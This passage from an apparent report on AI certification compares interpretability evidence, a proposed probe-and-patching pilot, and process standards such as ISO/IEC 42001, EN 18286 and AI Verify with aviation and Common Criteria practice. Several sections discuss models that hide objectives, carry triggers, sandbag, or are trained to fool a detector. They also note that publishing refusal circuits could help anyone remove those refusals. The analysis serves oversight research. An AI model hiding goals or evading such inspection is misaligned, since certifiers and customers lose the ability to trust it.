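Seth and Sankarapu made a stronger case for internal evidence in an earlier paper, *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025). They propose using such evidence as a basis for audits, certification, insurance and purchasing decisions. They want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separable parts and permanent logs that link each output to the computations behind it. A certifier could then repeat a standard intervention on every new version to check that a safety mechanism still works.

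The same paper warns of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny. It also cites research suggesting that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well. An auditor who sees a neat diagram of how the agent protects private data may stop asking questions, even if the diagram describes only one of several mechanisms. The certificate would be as fragile as one based on behavioural tests, though it would look more scientific.

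Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They respond by requiring three kinds of internal evidence and giving weight to agreement between them. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. In their plan, the comparison before and after training may track the same direction in the activations that the probe found. If the probe has picked up an incidental clue, both results may be wrong.

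### A pilot for certifying with internal evidence

The proposed pilot is voluntary and has six elements. The telephone company could submit a claim such as "the agent reliably refuses to reveal account data to a caller who is not the account holder".

1. Claim form. The claim must say that the model reliably does something in a stated context, and the verifier must be able to judge whether it did so on test cases that the provider has not seen. The privacy claim qualifies.
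2. Three lines of evidence. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the provider supplies a linear probe that detects when a caller is asking for someone else's data, an activation-patching experiment that identifies parts of the network the refusals depend on, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the relevant circuit emerged during safety training.
3. Fixed floors. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum results before the test. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, disabling the identified parts must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the difference before and after training must be above zero. The provider and verifier may agree on stricter limits but not on looser ones.
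4. Sealed reproduction. The verifier repeats the analysis in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps the weights and training data hidden from outsiders. It runs the provider's published code and logs any departure from it.
5. Capped computing. The parties fix a budget in advance, for example one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip. This keeps the provider's costs down and stops the verifier from searching until something looks bad.
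6. Publication whatever the result. The verifier reports whether it reproduced the evidence fully, partly or not at all.

The last element guards against selective reporting, but developers would also have to register each attempt, as in behavioural testing, because they can practise privately against minimum thresholds they already know.

The first element excludes the claim that most needs internal evidence, which is that the agent has no hidden objective. That claim is not about what the agent reliably does in a given context, and no set of test cases can settle it. The company could submit a narrower claim, such as "the agent reliably tells customers about refunds they are owed", but an agent might satisfy it in every test case and still try to keep refunds low in other situations. The pilot would therefore provide evidence about how a known good behaviour works, although the main reason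 to run it is concern about bad behaviours that have not been identified.

Seth and Sankarapu based the 0.95 floor on probes that detected deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. Success at that task is little evidence that a probe can recognise requests for someone else's data. The floor is also too low for rare events, since the *AgentDecept* probe would have met it despite missing most deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate.

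The second floor becomes easier to meet as the agent becomes more reliable. Suppose the agent refuses 99.9% of improper requests, and the verifier measures the spread across batches of 1,000 independent requests. The standard deviation would be about 0.1 percentage points. A part of the network would then meet the floor if disabling it reduced refusals from 99.9% to 99.75%, but so small a drop is weak evidence that the refusals depend on that part. The verifier would also need to set an absolute minimum effect.

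Comparing the model before and after training could lead the verifier to reject a good product. If the telephone company bought a model that already protected private data, the company's own training would add no measurable protection. To start the comparison earlier, the verifier would need the supplier's previous version of the model, which may not be available. Some of the protection may also come from the agent's instructions or database permissions, which training does not affect.

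Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible in sealed environments for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call full patching aspirational for models with more than 405 billion, because running such models in current sealed environments would add prohibitive cost. The pilot is therefore practical mainly for smaller models, although the most serious claims often concern the largest ones.

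Finally, a provider could optimise for the test. It might train the agent to represent "this caller is not the account holder" along one clear direction, so that a probe finds it easily, even if the agent's decisions depend on something else. The patching experiment gives some protection against this, because disabling a direction the agent doesn't rely on should have little effect on refusals. But a provider could also train a mechanism that does produce refusals in the tested conditions and fails elsewhere. Publishing which parts of the model produce the refusals would also help anyone with the weights remove those refusals.

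### Five dimensions for judging internal evidence

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's internals. These dimensions are broader than the pilot's requirements but have no pass marks.

| Dimension | Question | What the pilot requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene? | An intervention, but no comparison with the scores |
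| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Nothing |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and wordings? | A repeat with the provider's code |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | A partial test of necessity |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | Nothing |

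The missing test of specificity matters most for the privacy claim. Suppose the agent normally refuses 99% of improper requests, and disabling one part of the network cuts this to 20%. The necessity score is the share of the original performance that disappears:

necessity = 1 − 0.20 / 0.99 ≈ 0.80

This looks like strong evidence that the part protects private data. But if the same change also cuts the agent's accuracy on ordinary bills from 95% to 30%, the part may simply be needed for reading messages. Specificity compares the effect on the behaviour under study with the total effect on all the behaviours tested:

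specificity = 79 / (79 + 65) ≈ 0.55

If accuracy on bills had fallen by only 2 percentage points, specificity would have been about 0.98. The pilot's floor does not distinguish the two cases. The pilot also does not require the usual comparison with random parts of the same size, which would take little extra work to add.

The pilot also provides too little evidence of stability. A verifier that runs the provider's code and gets the same result has confirmed only the calculation. It would learn more by retraining the probe on a different sample of conversations or by rewording the callers' requests. A test of completeness would show whether the identified parts explain nearly all the refusals or only the easy ones. Barez and colleagues test this by measuring the share of inputs on which an intervention has a meaningful effect.

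Human interpretability is less urgent for a certificate about privacy, because a mechanism can be reliable even if few people understand it. It would matter if the certifier relied on a written explanation to predict how the agent would treat new kinds of caller. The certifier could then compare the accuracy of assessors' predictions with and without the explanation.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any thresholds may be arbitrary until researchers calibrate them, that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies, and that a method may score well on one kind of task and badly on another. A standard could reduce the testing by requiring only the dimensions relevant to the claim, but it would still have to justify its thresholds with results from models whose faults are known.

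### Supplement, trigger or condition

A standard could treat internal evidence as a supplement that the certifier weighs alongside other evidence, as a trigger for more testing, or as a condition a product must meet to pass.

Suppose 10 of every 100 models submitted have a hidden objective. Inspection flags half of those 10 and one in five of the 90 without one. Of the 23 models flagged, 5 have a hidden objective and 18 are false alarms.

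When inspection supplements behavioural tests, a clean result reduces the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 10% to about 6.5%, and an alarm raises it to about 22%. Neither result is decisive, so the certificate would have to report the inspection's error rates along with its outcome. Nobody can currently provide those rates for naturally occurring flaws. A standard could still admit inspection results as supplementary evidence, provided they did not replace any behavioural test or widen the claim on the certificate.

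If internal evidence were used as a trigger, each of the 23 alarms would lead to further tests. If a probe indicated that the telephone company's agent might be concealing something about refunds, the certifier could stage several hundred conversations with customers who were owed money and check every reply against the bill. A false alarm would take up the developer's time and money, but the developer would keep its certificate. This role suits methods that are better for finding possible problems than for proving them. The standard would have to specify the follow-up tests in advance, because developers would otherwise have a strong incentive to dismiss alarms as false. It would also need a rule for alarms that the tests neither confirm nor explain, such as removing the affected claim from the certificate.

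A trigger works only when inspection raises an alarm. Inspection would raise no alarm for five of the ten models with hidden objectives, and they would proceed as usual. The certifier therefore could not reduce its ordinary testing after a clean inspection.

If passing the same inspection were a condition of certification, it would reject 18 sound models and still pass five with hidden objectives. Customers might assume that no certified model had a hidden objective. A pass mark would also give developers a strong reason to train models to evade the detector. Keeping the probes secret would make this harder, but it would reduce outside scrutiny, just as keeping test prompts secret does.

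A weaker condition would require the developer to allow an inspection and publish the result, without requiring a particular score. This would build the record of errors needed to set sensible thresholds later, without rejecting products based on an unproven method. The pilot's approach is similar, in that a failure to reproduce the evidence is a result to publish.

A scored condition is easier to defend for a narrow claim about a known mechanism, such as the one that makes the agent refuse improper requests, because researchers can test the claim by intervening on the mechanism. Even then, a good behavioural test may already answer the customer's question, and the certifier would have to show that the internal requirement catches failures the test misses. No score yet justifies a pass on the claim that no hidden objective exists. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the pilot cannot make internal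 evidence reproducible enough, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

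## What the general AI standards require

General AI standards apply to any kind of AI system, whereas specialised ones cover fields such as aviation or secure computing. Most come from four sources: ISO and IEC internationally, CEN and CENELEC in Europe, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, and the government of Singapore. They describe in some detail how a developer should organise its testing but rarely specify how good the results must be. None of the main standards makes an inspection of a model's internals a condition for passing.

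### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. In July 2026 the committee had 44 published standards and 48 under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, is the one companies can be certified against.

ISO/IEC 42001 has general requirements on leadership, planning and review, and an annex of 38 controls, which are measures for managing the risks of AI. The control on testing requires the company to define and document how it will verify that its AI system meets its specification and validate that the system suits its intended use. The company must also specify criteria for using these checks. The accompanying guidance mentions test methods, the choice of test data and criteria for release, but the company decides all three.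 It may also leave out a control if it records a justification in a document called the statement of applicability.

An auditor of the telephone company would ask for the test plan, the results and the record of who approved the release. If the company released an agent that exceeded the company's own limit and did not explain why, the auditor could report a failure to conform. The auditor could also question the risk assessment behind a lenient limit, but the standard gives no figure to compare the limit with. The standard also does not require anyone to examine weights or activations.

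ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the certification bodies, such as what their auditors need to know about AI. A well-qualified auditor is more likely to notice a weak test plan, but still has to judge it against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42007, which Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026, comes closer to product certification. It is meant to provide a framework and guidance for people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Whoever runs such a scheme would still have to choose the tests and the pass marks.

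### Standards for testing and robustness

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing, including work on red teaming, and could supply some of the detail that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. Portail Qualité also listed this series as under development in July 2026. Testing standards usually describe how to plan, run and record a test, and leave the pass mark to whoever orders the test. A red-teaming standard could still settle questions that change the result, such as whether a hundred messages from one attacker count as one attempt or a hundred.

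ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, is further along. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated range. The simplest method of this kind is interval analysis. Suppose the telephone company uses a tiny network to decide whether a customer may pay in instalments. It takes two numbers, a and b, and approves the request if this score is above zero:

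score = 2 × max(0, a − b) − 0.5

The assessor wants to know whether the answer could change while a stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and b between 0.2 and 0.4.

1. The difference a − b is smallest at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and largest at 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9.
2. Both values are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing.
3. Doubling the range and subtracting 0.5 gives a score between 0.5 and 1.3.

The score is always positive, so the network approves every request in the range. The proof covers infinitely many inputs and does not require the assessor to run the network.

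Interval analysis works less well on larger networks because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. If a network calculates the same value, between 0.5 and 0.9, in two places and subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but interval analysis gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. This overestimate grows from layer to layer until the range is too wide to prove anything. More exact methods need far more computation.

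The assessor needs the network's weights for such a proof, so ISO/IEC 24029 comes closer than the other general standards to requiring white-box access. But the proof concerns the network's outputs, and would not show which concepts the network represents or whether it has a hidden objective. The standard also doesn't fix how large the range of inputs must be, so a company could prove that its network is robust to changes too small to matter. For a language model, it is also hard to define a range of harmless changes to a message.

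### Explainability for users and interpretability as safety evidence

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, mainly covers the explanations that different groups need from an AI system, though its title includes both "explainability" and "interpretability". These groups include end users, policymakers, industry and researchers. The document offers guidance and describes methods of explanation and the purposes they suit. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish on subjects that aren't ready for a full international standard.

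Suppose a customer asks why the telephone company's agent refused her a refund, and the agent replies that the overcharge happened more than six months ago, which is outside the company's time limit. This explanation meets her needs because it is clear and relevant to her case, and she can check the date and appeal. An assessor looking for a hidden objective would want to know whether the date caused the refusal, or whether the agent would have found some other reason to keep the money. That requires evidence that matches the computation inside the model, even if only a specialist can follow it.

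Many explanation methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. Shapley values, a popular technique from game theory, divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose a credit-scoring model gives an applicant a score of 0.2 with no information about her, 0.5 with only her payment history, 0.3 with only her income and 0.8 with both. Payment history raises the score by 0.3 if it is included first and by 0.5 if it is included second, so its average contribution is 0.4. Income raises it by 0.1 or 0.3, an average of 0.2. The two contributions add up to 0.6, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

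This calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so in this report's terms it is behavioural evidence. Two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs get the same Shapley values, whatever happens inside them. A model with a hidden trigger, like the compromised one in Shakhovska and colleagues' proof, would get the same explanation as a sound model if the trigger never appeared in the data.

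Inconsistent terminology makes the two purposes easier to confuse. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in light of its purpose. Researchers who study activations use "interpretability" for the study of mechanisms. If a certification standard asked for "interpretability evidence" without defining it, one developer might submit a patching experiment and another a leaflet explaining the system's output to customers.

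### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

In Europe, a standard can have legal consequences that an ISO certificate lacks. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in ten areas of the AI Act, including risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The two bodies formed their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The requested standards are for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. The telephone company's customer-service agent would probably not be high-risk, but a model the company used to screen job applicants could well be.

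The first of these standards is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It did not yet give a presumption of conformity, because the Official Journal had not published a reference to it. The standard became applicable on 14 October through a Commission implementing decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the reference five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

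The presumption is narrow. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the presumption covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, including written procedures for testing before, during and after development. The requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight, are in other articles, which the European Commission identifies as Articles 9 to 15 in its formal request for the standards.

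The difference matters if an authority challenges the telephone company's hiring model. The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so the authority has to show that the company does not conform. EN 18286 gives the company this advantage in a dispute about its quality management, but not in one about how often the model wrongly rejects good applicants. There, the company has to demonstrate its compliance by other means.

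iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of a public draft of the standard from October 2025. The draft has clauses on verification and validation, changes to the system, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. None of its clause headings concerns weights or activations. The draft has no normative references, meaning other documents that a provider would have to apply in order to comply, so it did not make any outside test method compulsory. An annex does describe how it relates to other harmonised standards.

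EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft includes a table of corresponding clauses for companies that already use the international standard. The main difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 has a company set objectives for its own use of AI, while the European draft defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. The draft's risk provisions also explicitly cover health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission says it requested a new standard because of this difference in goals and definitions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not bring a presumption of conformity with the Act.

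### The unfinished European standards

The standards most likely to affect behavioural tests are still drafts. In Europe, a draft first goes to enquiry, when national standards bodies consult the public, send comments and vote.

| Subject | Document | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
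| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened, August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | German project opened, August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development, July 2026 |

Unusually, the risk management draft went to the Commission before the enquiry. JTC 21 finished it in December 2025 and sent it with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), followed in May. The drafts on logging and cybersecurity also reached enquiry that month, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026).

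In May 2025 the German standards body DIN opened a project for a single part covering both accuracy and robustness, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as "high-level horizontal requirements". JTC 21 later divided the work, and on 4 August 2026 DIN opened a separate project for each subject. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the scope of the accuracy part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for systems in any sector. A document this broad is unlikely to set a maximum error rate, but it could specify how providers must measure error rates, which would be valuable to a certifier.

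To speed up the work, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures at their meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025. A European standard normally needs a positive enquiry and then a formal vote on the final text. The package lets CEN and CENELEC publish a standard after a positive enquiry without the formal vote, and leave remaining comments for the next version. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the package also assigned small drafting groups to complete late texts.

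The shortcut saves time but reduces scrutiny. If a national body pointed out during the enquiry that a draft had no usable test for robustness, the standard could still be published, and the correction might not come until a later edition. EN 18286 did have a formal approval vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

People outside JTC 21 have few ways to find out why a draft includes or omits a particular requirement. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In September she opened an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the process (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025).

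The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises a complaint that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the complainant also called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The complainant wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and release minutes and working documents. The Commission had told the complainant that data protection and copyright prevented the release of the minutes. The Ombudsman also asked the Commission whether it would write its own "common specifications" if CEN and CENELEC delivered deficient standards.

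The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She acknowledged the Commission's efforts to make the process inclusive, but asked what legal means it had to require more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though she cannot compel it to act.

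Published minutes would help a certifier as well as the public. If a standard requires "appropriate" robustness, for example, the minutes might show whether the committee rejected a specific test as impractical or never discussed one.

### NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation

NIST does not certify AI systems. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary and explicitly leaves organisations and policymakers to decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, does more detailed work on testing.

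In January 2026 CAISI published *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* as draft guidance for comment. In an automated benchmark, a program presents the tasks and scores the replies. The guidance covers how to choose a goal and a suitable benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results. It could help a certifier reject weak evidence, such as a score reported without the model's settings or a margin of error. But it sets no pass mark, so a developer could follow every practice and still report a very poor score. It also doesn't cover expert red teaming or trials with human users.

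NIST is also preparing material for a broader standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In a project that began in 2025, NIST writes "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it revises after public comment and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. It published an outline of the TEVV draft in July 2025. A standards body would still have to turn the draft into a standard by consensus, so a certifier could not use it for some time.

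### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify combines technical tests with a questionnaire. The government launched it as a pilot in 2022 and released the software as open source in 2023. The framework has eleven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and links each one to evidence that a company can produce. For robustness, the chain works as follows:

1. The principle is that a system should keep working when it meets unexpected inputs.
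2. The software alters the test data, for example by blurring images, and measures how much accuracy the model loses.
3. The company answers questions about its procedures with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and cites documents in support.
4. A report presents the test results and the answers together.

AI Verify's software tests only fairness, explainability and robustness. The evidence for the other eight principles comes from the questionnaire. The explainability test includes Shapley values, so it too can work from the model's inputs and outputs. AI Verify does not set ethical standards or pass marks, and it does not guarantee that a system is safe. A company can run the whole assessment itself, which makes the result a first-party report in ISO's terms.

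The original software was for conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images. For language models, Singapore released a separate tool in 2024, Project Moonshot, which combines benchmarks and red teaming. In 2025 it released a draft "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models. The kit covers the disclosure of sensitive data, among other risks, so it is closer to the telephone company's claim than most general standards are. The company would still have to set its own limit of 1 disclosure in 1,000 conversations.

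### The documents compared

| Document | What it certifies | Behavioural tests | Thresholds | Model internals | Status in December 2026, or at the date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | The company plans and chooses them | None | No requirement | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Nothing itself; it governs certifiers for 42001 | None of its own | None | No requirement | Published 2025 |
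| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Nothing itself; it covers test methods | Its subject, including red teaming | Usually left to the user in such standards | Not settled | Under development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Nothing itself; it covers robustness methods | Statistical and empirical tests | None | Formal proofs use the weights | First two parts published |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Nothing itself; it offers guidance | No requirement | None | Methods of explanation, for many audiences | Published 2025 |
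| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | The provider needs procedures for them | None | No requirement | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, 18229, 18282 and 18285 | Risk management, trustworthiness, cybersecurity, conformity assessment | Most likely under accuracy and robustness | Not settled | Not settled | Drafts |
| CAISI benchmark guidance | Nothing | How to run and report them | None | Outside its scope | Draft for comment, January 2026 |
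| NIST's TEVV draft | Nothing | Its subject | Not settled | Not settled | Outline, July 2025 |
| AI Verify | Nothing; it produces a report | For three of eleven principles | None | Explanations from inputs and outputs | In use |

### Why standards bodies favour process

A process standard specifies what a developer has to do, such as keeping a test plan, while a performance standard specifies what the product has to achieve, such as staying within a maximum rate of disclosures. In other fields, standards bodies usually prefer performance standards to design rules. The World Trade Organization's code of practice for these bodies recommends performance requirements wherever appropriate, partly because design rules can keep out foreign products that work equally well.

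Performance requirements are hard to set in general AI standards because these standards cover so many products. An error rate of 5% might be acceptable in a film recommender but intolerable in a system that controls a water supply. A single figure that suited both would be too lenient to protect anyone. A committee could set a separate figure for each use, but it would need to know each field well and keep the list up to date.

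A committee of technical experts also has a weaker claim than a buyer or a legislature to decide how much harm is acceptable. The 1 in 1,000 limit implies that some customers' data will be disclosed. A buyer can accept that risk in a contract, and a legislature can accept it on the public's behalf. Committee members from competing companies also find it easier to agree that everyone should have a test plan than to agree on a limit that some of their own products would fail.

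Measurement is a further obstacle. A limit on harmful replies means little until people agree on which prompts to test and on a sufficiently accurate grader. Benchmarks also go out of date. If a 2024 standard had required a certain score on SWE-bench Verified, companies might still have been working towards it in 2026, after OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark as faulty.

Research on regulation gives this approach some support. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that rules about internal planning are most useful when firms differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure results. Both conditions describe AI fairly well. However, the case for such rules weakens as measurement improves, and a laboratory can already count disclosures in test conversations.

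### The critics' case and the reply

Critics object that a process certificate can hide a bad product, since a company can pass with a lenient limit. Customers who see the certificate are likely to assume that someone has judged the product safe, when the auditor may have judged only the procedures. Seth and Sankarapu's idea of fragile assurance applies here, because evidence that a company has a procedure does not show that its system is safe.

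The objection is more serious when a standard has legal force. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), argued that the Act would leave important decisions about fundamental rights to private standards bodies with little experience of such rights. A standard that leaves out a threshold passes those decisions to each developer, which has a commercial interest in the outcome.

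Defenders can reply that process requirements make a developer's decision visible. Once the telephone company has written down a limit of 1 in 100 and its reasons, an auditor, a buyer or a court can challenge them. Without the requirement, the company might never have set a limit. Article 9 of the AI Act relies on a similar idea. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires them to declare the system's level of accuracy in its instructions for use, so a weak figure can at least be compared with a competitor's.

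That reply depends on public disclosure, and much of what a management audit examines stays between the company and the auditor. A declared figure is also of little use if developers measure it differently. Two companies could both claim fewer than 1 disclosure in 1,000 conversations when only one had run a large enough test to support the claim.

A general standard could address this without setting an acceptable rate such as 1 in 1,000. It could require every claimed rate to come with an upper confidence limit, a description of where the test conversations came from, and the grader's measured error rate. A sector committee, a legislature or the buyer would then choose the acceptable rate for each product. This would give critics comparable results without requiring the standards body to decide how much harm society should accept. It would not satisfy those who want a minimum level of safety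 for every product, since a buyer with little bargaining power may have to accept whatever rate the seller offers.

In Europe, such rules would fit most naturally in the parts of prEN 18229 on accuracy and robustness. These parts are among the least advanced drafts, so EN 18286 gives providers a presumption of conformity for their testing procedures before any harmonised standard specifies how to measure the properties being tested.

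## Certification schemes that already look inside the product

Certifiers of aircraft software and secure computer products have asked for evidence from inside the product for decades, while the general AI standards don't address a model's internals. Certifiers can ask for this evidence because engineers designed those products part by part and recorded what each part is for. A trained neural network has no such record, so aviation regulators are working out what to ask for instead.

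### Aircraft software and structural coverage

DO-178C, the main international standard for aircraft software, dates from 2011. It sorts software into levels by how serious a failure would be, from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, down to level E, where it would not affect safety. At levels A to D, the developer writes requirements and tests the software against them. At levels A to C, the developer must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised.

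Suppose a program controls the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft brake after landing. It contains one decision with two conditions:

if the aircraft is on the ground AND the pilot has pulled the lever, deploy the reversers

| Level | Coverage required | Tests that achieve it here |
|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement runs at least once | On the ground with the lever pulled |
| B | Each decision also comes out both true and false | The same test, and one in the air with the lever not pulled |
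| A | Each condition also changes the outcome by itself | On the ground with the lever pulled; on the ground without it; in the air with it pulled |

If the programmer typed OR instead of AND, the program would still pass the tests listed for levels B and C. The last test for level A would expose the mistake, because the reversers would deploy in the air. Engineers call the level A rule modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

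Tests derived from requirements check that a program does what somebody asked for, and may miss anything else it does. Suppose an engineer left in a shortcut that deploys the thrust reversers whenever someone enters a maintenance code. No requirement mentions the maintenance code, so no test uses it, and the program passes. The coverage measurement shows that the shortcut's lines never ran during testing. The developer must then add a missing requirement or test, remove the lines, or show that they cannot run in this version of the product. DO-178C has developers derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage as a check, because writing a test merely to make the lines run would defeat the purpose.

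A test suite with high coverage can still be poor at detecting faults. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared 31,000 test suites for five Java programs. After controlling for the number of tests in a suite, it found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the number of faults detected. Coverage is more useful for finding code that nobody has tested or explained.

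### Common Criteria: more design evidence and more testing

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) applies to security products such as smart cards and firewalls. The developer lists its security claims in a document called the security target, and a laboratory checks them. The scheme has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), and the higher levels require harder tests and more evidence about the design.

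| Level | Evidence about the inside | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | A basic description of the interfaces | The laboratory's own tests and a search for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | An outline of the design | The developer's test records, and attacks that need only basic skill and resources |
| EAL4 | A detailed design, and the source code of the security functions | Tests of the internal design, and somewhat stronger attacks |
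| EAL7 | A mathematical description of the design, with proofs that its parts agree | Tests down to the source code, all repeated by the laboratory, and attacks that need high skill and resources |

Design evidence and testing support each other. A tester who has read the source code knows where an attack is likely to work, and the design documents show which functions still need a test. Access to a model's weights can also help an AI auditor run better behavioural tests, as the retraining experiments on sandbagging showed.

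A higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) means the laboratory examined the claim more thoroughly, but the claim may be modest. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements written for settings where users were well managed and not hostile, so a buyer worried about determined attackers would have learned little from the level alone.

Countries have also become more cautious about recognising each other's detailed evaluations. Under their 2014 agreement, they generally recognise certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product was evaluated against a jointly agreed set of requirements for its type. One aim of the agreement was to make results reproducible across laboratories at reasonable cost. Interpretability evidence is even harder to reproduce, because two laboratories may choose different probes and have no design documents to check them against.

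### Neuron coverage

Structural coverage tells a certifier almost nothing about a neural network, because the code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana demonstrated this in *DeepXplore* (2017), where ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code in every network they tested. They proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a set activation on at least one test input / all neurons

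The same ten inputs never activated more than 34% of the neurons. The team then searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several networks for the same task disagree. They found thousands of errors, including images on which a self-driving network would have steered into a guard rail.

But the comparison with code is weak. A programmer writes a line to do a particular job, whereas a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so activating it once does not test all of them. Neuron coverage also ignores combinations, and even 20 neurons can be on or off in more than a million ways. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks by looking for pairs of inputs where a change in one neuron switches another in the next layer, while the other neurons in the first one's layer stay the same. This test shows that one neuron affects another, but nobody has specified whether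 it should.

Later experiments found that neuron coverage is a poor guide to test quality. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues argued that the errors found in earlier work probably came from deliberately searching for inputs that fool a network, rather than from coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more directly by altering existing attack programs to favour inputs that raised it. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers. A standard that set a minimum neuron coverage could therefore make developers' tests worse.

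One proposed replacement measures how unusual an input looks to the network. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (2019), Kim, Feldt and Yoo compare the activations for a new input with those for the training examples:

surprise = distance to the nearest training example with the same label / distance from that example to the nearest one with a different label

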